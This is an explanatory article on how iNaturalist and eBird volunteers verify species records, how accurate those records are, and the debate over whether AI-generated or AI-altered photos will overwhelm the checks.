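# Can volunteer expert communities keep verifying records as AI-generated content grows?

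## How iNaturalist and eBird decide what to accept

iNaturalist and eBird are two of the largest projects in citizen science, which is research in which volunteers gather or sort the data. iNaturalist, which began in 2008, collects photographs and sound recordings of any living thing. At the end of 2023, it had 168 million checkable records from 2.9 million people (Mesaglio, *A Guide to iNaturalist*, 2024). eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology has run since 2002, collects birdwatchers' checklists of which species they observed, how many of each, where and when. It passed 2 billion observations in June 2025 (Birding Wire, *Milestones at the Cornell Lab*, 2026).

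Volunteers also check the records. On iNaturalist, any user can act as an identifier, naming the organism in their own or another person's record. On eBird, regional experts called reviewers judge unusual reports. There are more than 2,000 of them worldwide, according to Burgin's *eBird Reviewer Spotlight*. Hoaxes are not new in natural history, but generative AI (software that produces or alters images, sound and text on request) has made false evidence easy to produce. Whether volunteers can keep sorting true records from false ones depends first on what they check, which differs considerably between the two platforms.

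### A record on iNaturalist

According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record is verifiable if it has a date, coordinates and a photo or sound, and if the animal is wild and not a pet. A verifiable record starts with the status Needs ID, which means that not enough people have agreed on the animal's name yet.

iNaturalist's image-recognition software, which the site calls computer vision, suggests names to the observer. According to the site's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the default suggestions include only species that look similar to the one in the photo and that a separate location model predicts for the area. If the model predicts no lookalikes nearby, the software lists lookalikes from anywhere. The observer picks one of these names or enters another, and that becomes the first identification.

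Other users then add theirs. There are no requirements for becoming an identifier, and an expert's identification has no more weight than a beginner's, as Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, point out. From all the identifications the software works out a Community Taxon, the name that the identifiers jointly support. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* sets out the formula, which in simplified form is:

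score = agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

iNaturalist scores each possible name for a record by dividing the number of agreements by the total number of agreements and disagreements. An identification counts as an agreement if it gives that name or a more specific one within it. It counts as a disagreement if it gives an incompatible name, or if it gives a broader name and explicitly rules out the narrower one ("this genus, but not that species"). The software picks the most specific name that has at least two identifications and a score above two-thirds. If that name is at species level or below, and the record's other data meet the site's requirements, the record becomes Research Grade.

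A score of exactly two-thirds is not enough. Read from top to bottom, the rows below follow one record as identifications come in.

| Identifications for the species | Identifications against it | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | Needs ID (only one identification) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 of 2, or 100% | Research Grade |
| 2 | 1 | 2 of 3, or 66.7% | Needs ID |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 4, or 75% | Research Grade |
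| 3 | 2 | 3 of 5, or 60% | Needs ID |

When a species identification loses its majority, the record moves up to a broader group that everyone can accept. If one person says kingsnake and another says rattlesnake, the Community Taxon becomes Serpentes, the suborder that contains all snakes.

Under the formula, removing the status takes at least half as many dissenters as supporters, so one person can undo an agreement between two, but undoing an agreement among ten takes five. A specialist who finds a wrong name early can therefore correct it alone, but one who arrives after many people have agreed needs help. iNaturalist says its algorithm leans slightly towards dissent because dissenters are often right. The formula doesn't account for how people reached their identifications, so a second user who merely trusts the first one's name counts as much as one who examined the scales.

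A record can reach Research Grade without a species name if identifiers vote that a genus is the best anyone will get from the photo. Observers can also reject the community's name for their own records, but since October 2025 such a record qualifies for Research Grade only if its displayed name agrees with the community's.

Users vote separately on the rest of the record: whether the date and place look right, whether the organism was wild, whether the file contains evidence of an organism, and now whether someone used AI to add, remove or replace parts of the image or sound. If the votes against a record outnumber the votes for it on any of these points, the record drops to Casual, the lowest status. In practice, the votes on date and place mostly catch accidental errors. Mesaglio describes votes on the date as uncommon and says typical location errors include a land animal mapped far out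 at sea or a street scene mapped to dense forest. Users have little basis for voting against a wrong date or place that looks plausible.

About once a week, iNaturalist exports its Research Grade records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the largest international store of species records. It exports a record only if the observer has chosen one of three open licences, which include the default. The export also updates any names that have changed, so a correction on iNaturalist reaches GBIF within about a week. Datasets that researchers have already downloaded don't receive these corrections, which is why Callaghan and colleagues urge researchers to report the date of every download.

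### A record on eBird

An eBird record is one line on a checklist, such as "Barn Swallow, 4", with a place and a date. Before anyone sees it, software compares it with a filter, a table of the highest number of each species that local experts expect in that area at that time of year. In an example from eBird's help pages, the filter for Lubbock County, Texas, flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan Ravens and any report of more than 50 Horned Larks in June. The limit for Common Raven is zero all year, so the filter flags every report of one. The limit for Barn Swallow is zero only from November through February, when the birds should be elsewhere.

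Volunteers with local knowledge set these limits and revise them, in some regions every week. They can also adjust the limits to account for who is counting. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* mentions that reviewers may tighten the limit for Red-headed Woodpecker during popular winter counts, because many newcomers report that species when they mean the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker. Whenever a filter changes, the software rechecks all the region's old records against it, so a sighting that passed years ago may now need an explanation.

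A record inside the limits is an expected record and goes straight into the public database. *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, a critical audit of eBird by Streby, Anonymous and colleagues, cites a Cornell Lab figure that 94% of submissions are expected records. Reviewers can reject an expected record afterwards but, according to the audit, rarely do. If the record has a photo or recording, anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can also report that the file shows a different species, and the record then goes to a reviewer.

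When a record is unexpected, eBird's software prompts the observer for details and keeps the record out of public view until a reviewer has judged it. Reviewers look at written notes, photos and recordings, and may email the observer with questions. Rarer claims need stronger evidence, so the first record of a species in a region needs far more than a common bird seen two weeks later than usual. Reviewers then mark the record Accepted or Unconfirmed. An Unconfirmed record appears only on the observer's own list. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reported that reviewers had examined almost 23 million observations in more than 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds each, and had validated 57% of the records they evaluated.

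The review queue puts the newest records first, and some regions have only one or two reviewers, so an older or poorly documented record can wait a long time. Researchers who download eBird's main dataset get the accepted records and can choose to add the unvetted ones.

eBird decides on most records without a photo. All About Birds' *Macaulay Library’s Best Bird Photos 2026* (2025) reports more than 81 million photos in the Macaulay Library, which stores eBird's media. Even if each photo belonged to a different record, only about 4% of eBird's 2 billion observations could have one.

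iNaturalist's identifiers therefore check the name against evidence for every record that reaches Research Grade, but they mostly take the observer's word that the encounter happened at that place and time. eBird's filters check whether a claim is plausible for the place and date, and people look at evidence mainly when the claim is implausible. Like eBird's filters, iNaturalist's location model can pick out unlikely records, in this case those far from a species' predicted range. But iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* presents the model as a way for users to find records worth a second look. It also reports that the model makes mistakes, such as marking Italian Cave Salamanders in Germany as unexpected although users have recorded a well-documented introduced population there more than 60 times.

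### Three kinds of false record

A misidentified record describes a real encounter under the wrong species name. For example, a newcomer in Vermont might see a Red-bellied Woodpecker at the feeder and enter it as a Red-headed Woodpecker. iNaturalist and eBird have long dealt with this kind of error, and their checks suit it. If the record includes a photo, the photo still contains the evidence needed to correct the name.

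An altered record also starts from a real encounter, but someone has edited the photo or sound so that it no longer matches what was there. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes an iNaturalist case in which a photographer in central Brazil asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole, a common local bird, "look better". The tool added features of a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, and the result looked like a first record for the area. The photographer meant no harm, according to Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code*, and the platform has since hidden the image. In a case like this, an identifier can correctly name the species in the picture and still be wrong about the bird that was photographed.

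A fabricated record describes an encounter that never happened. In *Synthetic Species in Practice*, Anderson (2026), a mantis specialist, documents an AI-generated image of a mantis on iNaturalist. The user claimed to have found the insect in a Malaysian forest. An earlier fake that Anderson wrote up had impossible anatomy, but this one was plausible enough that a non-specialist might well have accepted it. On eBird, a user can fabricate a record of a common bird by typing a single line, without an image. eBird's rules treat both invented sightings and artificially generated media as data falsification, but they don't provide a way to detect either.

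### Miss rate, false rejection rate and reviewer load

Judging how well such a system works requires three measures. The miss rate is the share of false records that the checks accept. The false rejection rate is the share of true records that the checks refuse or leave undecided. This includes a correctly named beetle that stays at Needs ID for lack of a second opinion, and a real rarity that a reviewer leaves Unconfirmed. Reviewer load is the amount of checking work that arrives compared with the amount volunteers can do in the same time. A backlog builds up when more work keeps arriving than they can do.

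A platform can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One that accepted everything would have a false rejection rate of zero, no reviewer load and a miss rate of 100%. eBird comes close to this for common birds in season. Observers rarely lose a true record and reviewers have almost nothing to do, but an invented record of the same bird is accepted just as easily, as the audit by Streby and colleagues confirmed. For rarities the trade-off is reversed, and a true sighting with thin notes may never become public. iNaturalist asks for a second identification on every record, which gives it a chance to catch a wrong name on even the most ordinary one, but this creates far more work for identifiers and leaves a great many correct records undecided.

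Tighter checks create extra work for observers and reviewers when they flag accurate records. The Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources gives the example of the Dark-eyed Junco, which breeds along the high Skyline Drive in the Blue Ridge Mountains but is rare in summer across about 99% of the area that the filter covers. A limit that suits the valleys flags accurate reports from the ridge. Smaller filter areas would help with juncos but would not catch a fabricated record that stays inside the limits.

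The platforms' ordinary statistics do not show what share of false records their checks miss. In Kelling's figures, eBird's reviewers did not validate 43% of the records they evaluated. These included honest mistakes and, presumably, true sightings without enough documentation, but nobody knows the proportions. Measuring a miss rate requires an independent way of knowing which records were false. The rate will also differ by type of false record, since a check that catches most misidentified records may catch few altered ones.

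The share of false records in the database depends on how many are submitted, not only on the miss rate. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 submitted records are false, and the checks have a miss rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5%. They let in 10 false records and 931 true ones, so about 1% of the accepted data is wrong. If false submissions rise to 200 while true ones stay at 980, nearly 10% of the accepted data is wrong with the same error rates. Easily made fakes could therefore damage the database even if they were no more likely to pass the checks than earlier false records.

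### What a false record can cost

Ecologists use iNaturalist and eBird data to map where species live and how their ranges and migrations change. Callaghan and colleagues report that the number of publications using iNaturalist data rose tenfold over five years, and that policy documents such as environmental impact statements increasingly use it too. eBird data inform species management, habitat protection and law. At least 80% of recent contributions to GBIF come from citizen science platforms, so for many questions there is no large professional dataset to use instead.

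A false record matters more for some questions than for others. A few wrong sightings will hardly change a map built from thousands of sightings of a common bird. Callaghan and colleagues advise closer scrutiny of records that involve a threatened species or a new extension of range. In those cases, a single record may be most of the evidence. If the Brazilian blackbird record had stood, it could have made it seem that a species had moved when it hadn't. Developers also train identification software on photographs from these platforms, and The Next Web notes that manipulated images can make such software worse without anyone noticing. Observers then see the software's suggestions when they upload their next record.

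## Three views on whether volunteers can cope

The people who run, use and study these platforms disagree about how much harm easily made fakes will do. Some expect the existing communities to catch enough of them without new tools. Others expect the communities to fail, or think their checks never established whether a record was true. A third group, which includes iNaturalist staff, thinks volunteers can cope if the platforms give them better tools. Much of the argument takes place on iNaturalist's public forum, where identifiers discuss their work.

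### The communities will hold

The fullest case for this view comes from an identifier in the forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, who argues that an iNaturalist record is harder to fake than most things online because so many details have to fit together. Besides a convincing picture, the record needs the right season, so this identifier would look into a morel reported in October unless it belonged to one of the two species that fruit then. The location has to suit both the species and any habitat visible in the background. The account's other records also have to make sense, with no impossible journeys between sightings from around the same time. When something looks odd, identifiers check the rest of the account, which is how they already find users with wrong locations or stolen photos. Another participant adds that, at the moment, a faker would struggle to produce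 several matching photos of one animal from different angles.

People who use AI maliciously at scale also have little motive to target iNaturalist. They mostly want money or influence, which are easier to get through scams, fake reviews and forum bots than through fake wildlife records. iNaturalist doesn't pay its users, and it has a separate leaderboard for every group of organisms, so topping one brings little fame. The identifier therefore expects scattered, clumsy fakes, many of them from what the forum calls duress users, such as students who have to upload a quota of records for a class. Stealing a photo is also still easier than generating one. A participant in another thread, *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, compared 422 pages of copyright flags on iNaturalist with 12 pages of flags for AI images over the same period, but warned that the AI flag was new and that users were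 mostly catching the obvious cases.

On this view, even a fake that passes as genuine should do limited harm, because specialists don't rely on a single surprising record. The identifier in the first thread remembers startling finds that respected people had backed with DNA sequences, but it turned out that someone had posted the wrong sequence by mistake. This identifier now stays undecided about any surprising find until someone else repeats it, and expects researchers to contact the observers or visit the site before relying on it.

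All of these checks begin when something looks wrong, so the argument is much stronger for rare species than for ordinary records. Someone who invents a record of a common garden spider in June, in a town full of them, gets the season, habitat and location right without trying, and nobody waits for a second sighting. Identifiers also may not ask where a photo came from. One participant had seen many cases where several people confirmed the species in a blatantly stolen photo before anyone became suspicious.

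Altered records are an even bigger problem for this view. A photographer who uses an AI tool to "improve" a picture of a real bird was there on that day, so every detail except the bird fits, and the rest of the account is honest. The lack of a reward also doesn't deter someone who doesn't mean to deceive. The user who uploaded the Brazilian blackbird only wanted a nicer picture. This counts against a forum user's argument in *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test* that AI generators pose no real threat because unacceptable images get in only when users deliberately upload them.

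### Two old frauds

One forum participant who takes the first view points out that fraud has troubled science for centuries, and gives two examples from natural history. In the 1940s, a botanist planted rare plants on the Scottish island of Rum to support their own theories. The second example is the Hastings Rarities, a long run of improbable bird records from the south coast of England. The participant offers these cases as reassurance that science has survived fakery before, but concedes that both took decades to prove.

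Between 1892 and 1930, collectors and birdwatchers reported almost 600 rare birds from the area around Hastings, most of them as dead specimens. Sixteen were species or subspecies with no other British records at the time. According to the British Trust for Ornithology's *The Hastings Rarities Affair*, letters in the trust's archives show that ornithologists were suspicious by 1916. That year, the editor of the journal *British Birds* wrote to George Bristow, a local taxidermist who had handled many of the specimens. According to *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities* (2021), the editor refused to accept any more rarities from Bristow unless the ornithologist Norman Ticehurst saw them freshly dead. The number of new records fell, but the old ones stood until 1962, when *British Birds* published the case for removing 595 of them.

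The statistical part of that case compared groups of records, so it did not require proof that any particular bird was false. In *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities*, Nelder sorted sixty years of rarities from Kent and Sussex by how rare each species was in England. Around Hastings up to 1924, 243 of 516 occurrences (47%) belonged to the rarest class, species with fewer than 20 accepted English examples. In the same area after 1924, and in the rest of the two counties in both periods, the figure was 125 of 499 (25%). Nelder compared the two sets with a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from equal proportions. The result was 57.4; chance alone would produce a value above 6 only one time in twenty. The rarest birds near Hastings were also about twice as likely to be recorded in pairs or groups, and the peak years there did not match any peaks nearby.

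That gives the first view some support, since the clue was a pattern across many records, and identifiers now inspect account histories in much the same way. But the pattern was visible because the records were so rare and concentrated. A faker who invented records of common species, or spread them over many accounts, would leave a much weaker pattern.

Whether the Hastings records were fraudulent is still disputed. *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities* argues that the 1962 papers showed the records were improbable but did not prove fraud. Competitive collectors, a taxidermist with a network of suppliers, and good habitat could together have produced an unusual number of published rarities at Hastings. Eleven local ornithologists had inspected 283 of the 542 specimens, either fresh or newly mounted, for signs that the bird had died nearby, such as fresh blood. The accusers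 later conceded that up to about 250 of the records could be genuine. BTO says the number of fraudulent records may never be known, and that other sightings have since restored most of the deleted species to the British list.

Both readings are a problem for people who expect communities to correct themselves. If Bristow or someone else imported the birds, experts who handled the specimens repeatedly accepted false records. If many of the birds were genuine, the correction discarded good records along with bad ones. The two cases also cannot show how many frauds went unnoticed. A delay of decades in correcting records matters more now that new ones reach researchers so quickly.

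### They will fail, or never verified truth

Streby and colleagues make the most radical criticism. In their audit, eBird accepted every invented record that fit its filters and fewer than a third of those just outside them. They conclude that the checks enforce expectations, and they describe a feedback loop. Birdwatchers use eBird's maps to decide where to go and what to look for. When they enter a checklist, the software lists the expected species, and they have to write in any others. Reviewers sometimes persuade them to change an unexpected species to an expected one. The resulting data then help set later expectations.

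According to Streby and colleagues, when a bird species spreads into a new county, eBird refuses most true reports of it until a reviewer changes the filter, and then accepts all reports, true or false. In the data, the species therefore appears to arrive when the filter changed. If the species later disappears, mistaken reports will keep passing until someone changes the filter again.

On AI fakes, Streby and colleagues think invalid accounts probably do little to the current eBird database, because its filters would produce much the same data whatever people submitted. They still want eBird to authenticate its users as part of wider repairs. They also reject the idea that fakers have little to gain, at least on eBird, which ranks users publicly and offers prizes for submissions. Some employers in bird research now ask job applicants for links to their eBird profiles.

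Alexander Lin-Moore, in a comment posted with the preprint by Streby and colleagues, replies that eBird's reviewers kept out most of the invented records that the filters flagged, so the system worked as intended. Streby and colleagues use the same refusals to estimate how often eBird refuses true sightings that are slightly out of range. Lin-Moore's reading is more direct because every record in the audit was invented, whereas the estimate assumes that reviewers would have treated a real observer with similar notes the same way. Lin-Moore also objects that Streby and colleagues could have tested their claim about ranges by comparing eBird with other data on birds known to have spread. They did not, so the circle remains a plausible mechanism, but nobody has measured the size of its effect. Lin-Moore's defence doesn't address the separate finding that eBird accepted every expected fake.

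Kris Anderson, the mantis specialist, has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist and, Ryan reports, is convinced that an AI-generated fake will eventually get into published science. In *Synthetic Species* (2026), Anderson calls on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomic work. A critic on the forum dismissed the article as a self-published opinion piece that generalised from a single iNaturalist record. That criticism is fair about how common such fakes are, but Anderson is warning about the damage one could do, since a single false description can put a species that doesn't exist into the literature.

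Other identifiers worry more about workload than deception. One writes in *Identify identifiers IDs* that burnt-out identifiers "sink under the flood" of new records. Another, who has been on the site for almost a decade, used to cover six or more orders of organisms, but now keeps to a single family and still usually has a backlog. During an algal bloom in South Australia, an identifier who sorts unnamed records faced page after page of dead fish that the observers had not even labelled as fish. Recruiting more people is not a simple answer, because newcomers make mistakes that others have to correct. One participant thought that 90% or more of users can't or shouldn't be active identifiers. Others answered that people learn by being corrected, and that beginners could at least sort plants from animals. These complaints are about the strain of checking genuine photographs, and AI-generated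 ones would add to it.

The participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* who compared the flags tried to show how the problems could combine. This user gave Google's Gemini two of their own photographs, a sharp close-up of a moth and a slightly blurred one of a jumping spider, and asked in one sentence for a new image based on each. A reverse image search would not trace the results, and Gemini even reproduced the blur and sensor noise of the spider photo. The user argued that such images could easily reach Research Grade because identifiers often confirm familiar species without opening the full record. Another participant agreed that anyone could be fooled, but saw this as one more uncatchable error in a dataset that already has many, such as wrong dates and borrowed photos.

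### Volunteers can cope if the platforms help

Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, set out the third view in a July 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. His co-authors included Tony Iwane, iNaturalist's director of community support. Lees praises the volunteers' skill and the time they give, but suspects they will need tools that flag doubtful records.

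Lees and Iwane share some of the first group's optimism. In the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, Lees says that outright hoaxes are still rare and often easy to spot, and Iwane thinks most cases are not malicious. They worry most about edits like the one behind the Brazilian blackbird, because wildlife photographers routinely use AI to remove a branch or sharpen a feather. Users had flagged only about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use. The problem could be tiny, or most altered images could be going unnoticed. According to the commentary, the true scale is unknown.

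Lees and co-authors propose that platforms authenticate images, check the metadata that cameras attach to files, and teach users what AI editing can do to a picture. Education would help photographers who don't realize that an edit changed the bird, but it wouldn't stop deliberate fakers. Authentication and metadata checks could help with both groups, though forum users point out that anyone can rewrite ordinary camera metadata with free tools. iNaturalist's new flags and votes for AI images let volunteers act on a suspicion, but volunteers still have to notice suspicious images unaided, which Lees expects to get harder.

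### The factual questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could answer.

1. How often do volunteers name the organism correctly when the photo is real? If they often agree on wrong names, the first view is in trouble before anyone uploads a fake.
2. What share of invented records do the checks accept? Trends in the accepted data can't settle this. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, users discussed a paper by Xinming Du which reports that eBird records of rare species in unlikely parts of Brazil rose by about 22% after AI tools spread. An eBird reviewer in Brazil offered a duller explanation: visitors start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running while they drive to the forest. A planted test would be more informative, and the user who experimented with Gemini proposed one, in which iNaturalist staff would supervise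 the upload of a few generated records and count how many reached Research Grade.
3. Can identifiers recognise generated and altered photos when nobody has warned them to look? People who already know that one of the pictures is fake have an easier task than someone working through a queue.
4. Can volunteers check records as fast as they arrive? The first view assumes that somebody has time to open the account history.
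5. Do the proposed remedies catch false records without turning away true ones or adding to the volunteers' work? The third view depends on this more than the other two do.

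## How accurate volunteer identifications are when the photo is real

In December 2025 iNaturalist asked experienced identifiers to recheck a random sample of its records. About 5,500 of the records were Research Grade, meaning identifiers had already agreed on a name. According to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.5* (2025), about 5,000 of these (91%) were named correctly, 76 (about 1%) were named incorrectly, and roughly 450 (8%) remained uncertain.

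An error rate near 1% would strongly support the view that volunteer communities can keep verifying records as AI-generated content grows. The strength of this evidence depends on who rechecked the identifications, what "uncertain" means, and which species the average includes.

### How the experiments work

iNaturalist has run six of these Observation Accuracy Experiments since January 2024, the latest (version 0.6) in early 2026. Each one starts with a random draw from the whole database. The first two rounds used 1,000 records each, and the latest used 10,000.

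iNaturalist then looks for several validators for each record, choosing them by their history on the site and not by their qualifications. In the December 2025 round, people could validate a species or group in a given country if they had made at least three "improving identifications" of it there. An improving identification is the first suggestion of a name that the community later supports. Suppose one user labels a photo "duck", a second says "mallard" and a third agrees with "mallard". The first two users have each made an improving identification, but the third has not, so nobody can qualify just by agreeing with others.

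Each validator receives a link to a set of records, a deadline, and instructions to give every record the most specific name they can. iNaturalist compares their answers with the names on the records.

| Validator's answer for a record named "mallard" | Score |
|---|---|
| Mallard, or a subspecies of mallard | Correct |
| "Duck", without ruling out mallard | Uncertain |
| Two validators give conflicting answers | Uncertain |
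| "Duck", and the photo doesn't show that it is a mallard | Incorrect |
| A different species of duck | Incorrect |

The incorrect records therefore include some whose names were more specific than the photo could support, even if the guess happened to be right.

Accuracy is the share of records scored as correct. A database that labelled every photo only "animal" or "plant" would score very well, so iNaturalist also calculates precision, which is 1 divided by the number of species in the named group. A record identified to species has a precision of 100%, and one identified only to a genus of four species has a precision of 25%.

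### How uncertain records affect the result

In the first round, 95% of Research Grade records were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect, according to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*. The correct share was 97% in the second round and 95% in the third and fourth, all in the first half of 2024. It was lower in December 2025, at 91%, because the uncertain share had grown; the incorrect share had fallen slightly, from 2% to 1%. iNaturalist suggests that more records went without a qualified opinion because it had contacted about 1,000 fewer validators, while the response rate stayed at about 60%.

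Subtracting 91% from 100% therefore gives only an upper limit on the error rate. In the December round, 1.4% of the Research Grade records were wrong if every uncertain record had the right name, and 9.5% were wrong if none did. For this reason, iNaturalist planned to report a high and a low estimate of accuracy when it designed the experiments.

The true error rate is probably much nearer the low end of the range. iNaturalist says many of the uncertain records are almost certainly correct but never reached a suitable validator. But a record also counts as uncertain when validators disagreed or when one could confirm only the genus from the photo, and those records are probably harder than average to identify. If one in ten of the uncertain records were wrong, the error rate would be about 2.2%.

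Participants in the 2026 round described how a good record can end up as uncertain. In the forum thread *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a user who makes over 90% of their identifications in Tasmania reported receiving plants from all over Australia. Another Tasmanian said that they look like an expert in several genera because the island has only a few species of each, and that identifiers in Victoria, who have more species to tell apart, will be less confident but more skilled. On each of this user's records, about half a dozen Tasmanians had said they could identify the plant only to genus.

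Some participants wanted iNaturalist to send people records only from the regions where they make most of their identifications. Others objected that many people, especially experts, identify species from places where they don't live. A supporter replied that the limits could be based on where people identify, not where they live, so an expert on Australian rushes who lives in the Netherlands would still receive Australian records. One compromise was to use the smallest region that contains 90% of a person's identifications. That should reduce the uncertain share but would leave fewer validators for species that hardly anyone knows.

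Another thread, *Accuracy Experiment*, began with a user who noticed that incorrect and uncertain identifications in the 2026 results were more common among recent records than among old ones. This could mean that quality is slipping as the site grows, but another participant replied that people have had more time to correct older records. Some bars in the graph were also based on very little data: 24 records for 2015, 45 for 2016, and only five weeks of records for 2026. This participant saw an essentially flat line between 2017 and 2024, where the samples were larger. The graph can't separate the effect of a record's age from the effect of the period when it was made. One user suggested comparing records that were all one year old when checked, which would separate the two.

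### What agreement adds

Records that identifiers have not yet agreed on are much less accurate. In the second round, iNaturalist (2024) found that 79% of Needs ID records were correct, compared with 97% of Research Grade ones. Two other comparisons also suggest this. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a 2025 study by Mesaglio and colleagues in which 50 experts checked plant records from that state. In the forum thread *Computer vision performance summary data*, a user reviewed a few hundred recent records of British flies identified by iNaturalist's image-recognition software.

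| Records checked | Research Grade, correct | Without Research Grade, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, second round | 97% | 79% |
| Western Australian plants | 97% | 88% |
| British flies named by software | 93% | 41% |

The fly figures deserve less weight than the others because they come from one user's quick tally. They are still useful because flies are a difficult group and the gap between Needs ID and Research Grade records is so large. Among the Needs ID records, the user judged 22% of the identifications wrong and could not decide on another 36%. Among the Research Grade records, the user judged 3% wrong and could not decide on another 3%.

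Part of the gap exists because second identifiers catch some mistakes. But volunteers also agree on easy photos faster than on hard ones, so part of it exists because the difficult flies never reach Research Grade. The 93% is therefore a fair description of the flies that volunteers accepted, but a poor guide to how they would do on the rest.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the miss rate, the share of ordinary misidentifications that the checks accept. Of 1,000 records, about 600 would be Research Grade and 400 Needs ID, since 57% of the records in the first four rounds were Research Grade, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024). At the second round's percentages, 18 of the Research Grade records and 84 of the Needs ID records would not be scored as correct. If all 102 had wrong names, the checks accepted 18 of them, a miss rate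 of about 18%. The error rate in the accepted data is much lower, at 3%, because most submitted names are right to begin with.

By the same arithmetic, the false rejection rate is high, at about 35%, because 316 of the 898 correctly named records were still at Needs ID. Many of these are probably recent records that someone will confirm later, and some have correct but broad names, such as "beetles". Many records may only need an expert's attention. In the Western Australian study, according to Botany One, experts added more than 5,000 Research Grade identifications and refined over 2,400 broad names to species. A small share of records get stuck because users misunderstand the vote on whether a name can be improved. iNaturalist counted about 20,000 that had dropped to Casual for this reason.

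### Where the errors are

Accuracy varies widely between groups. By December 2025, the experiments had covered more than 18,600 Research Grade records, enough to estimate accuracy for some small categories. iNaturalist estimated that 76% of records of rare North American insects were correct, but the sample had only 74 records, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 85%. iNaturalist's *A larger experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (2024) reported 81% for common European fungi in the third round, with an interval of 68% to 91%. In these analyses, "rare" means that iNaturalist has fewer than 100 records of the species, which is not quite the same as being rare in the wild.

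Participants who studied the 2026 results saw a similar pattern. Species with 100 records or fewer had the lowest share of correct names, and species with more than 100,000 had the highest. The share was lower for fungi and protozoa than for most groups, and one user was surprised at how low it was for mammals and birds. North America had the highest share of any continent, perhaps because it has the most users.

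A random sample of records gives common species most of the influence on the average. One participant in the third round estimated that a sample of 10,000 would include about 25 mallards, and proposed giving each record a weight of

weight = 1 / √(number of records in the same parent group)

so that a record from a group with 10,000 records would have a tenth of the weight of one from a group with 100. The sample might then include about five mallards, leaving room for less familiar species. The result would no longer describe the average iNaturalist record, but it would be more useful to someone studying an obscure beetle.

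Records of a rare species can be unreliable even when identifiers make few mistakes. For example, if iNaturalist had 100,000 records of a common damselfly and 100 genuine records of a rare lookalike, mistaking one in every 1,000 of the common damselflies for the rare one would add 100 false records of the rare species. Half of the rare species' records would then be wrong, even though 99.9% of the two species' combined records would be right.

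iNaturalist came across this effect when it tested its location model. It sent a dragonfly expert the 223 records that the model rated as most unusual, about 0.01% of the total. The expert found that 197 of them (88%) were misidentified, according to iNaturalist's *Introducing the iNaturalist Geomodel*. In a similar test with 500,000 hoverfly records, 267 of the 365 most unusual ones (73%) had the wrong name. The rest of the dragonfly records included some real discoveries, such as a Slaty Skimmer in Colorado, beyond its known range.

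So the reassuring average applies least to the records that could change a range map. A researcher who downloads thousands of mallard records can usually tolerate the error rate, but one who finds a single dragonfly record outside the known range should treat it as a probable mistake until an expert has checked it. Callaghan and colleagues, who include iNaturalist staff, cite the 1% figure but still warn researchers that Research Grade doesn't guarantee a correct name.

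Errors can also hide a rare species under another name. In the third round, a validator assigned a photo from Mexico recognised what appeared to be *Bolitoglossa dofleini*, a salamander for which the validator could find no Mexican records in the literature or museum databases. This identification lowered the accuracy score, though the validator was still waiting for others to confirm it.

### Can the validators be trusted?

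The validators come from the same community whose work they are checking. They use iNaturalist's ordinary identification page, and comments on the third round show that they could see the names others had given. This creates pressure to agree. One participant was sure of an animal's genus but not its species, because it came from the Atlantic and they knew the Pacific fauna. They gave the genus, as instructed, but worried that others would take it as an objection to the species name. iNaturalist acknowledged a related concern, that some validators would confirm a species they could not have identified independently, so that an uncertain or incorrect record would be counted as correct.

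The entry requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because improving identifications on a person's own photos count towards the three. One participant was assigned a record of *Diplotaxis* (the name of both a mustard relative and a beetle) after identifying only their own three records of it. The participant had used names suggested by software and couldn't really verify them. If other users confirmed those names, this person qualified as a validator on the basis of the software's guesses.

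Another participant asked whether selecting validators this way could let overconfident identifications go uncaught. Some identifiers might confidently name a species from a photo when others think the photo can only show the genus. If validators must have a record of naming that species, the overconfident group will be eligible and the cautious group may not be. This could happen under the published rule for the December 2025 round, which required three improving identifications of the taxon.

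Another criticism in the comments was that validators know they are in an experiment, so they take more time and consult each other more than usual. The critic thought this would inflate the results, since records that receive several extra identifications become more accurate than ordinary ones with only two. iNaturalist scores the name on the sampled record against the validators' answers, so more careful validators should find more errors, provided the original name stays fixed. The critic would be right if iNaturalist scored the names after the validators had improved them. The extra effort is a problem only for measuring how well volunteers check records on a normal day.

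The critic had a better point about bees and wasps. Before the experiments, identifiers had reviewed nearly all the older North American records of several groups, including bumblebees and honeybees, and had rechecked many that were already Research Grade. These records belong in an estimate of the database's accuracy, but they don't show how reliable a quick agreement between two people is. The critic suggested testing Research Grade records that have exactly two precise identifications. This would especially help in judging how the site copes with more submissions, because busier identifiers will have less time to give third and fourth opinions.

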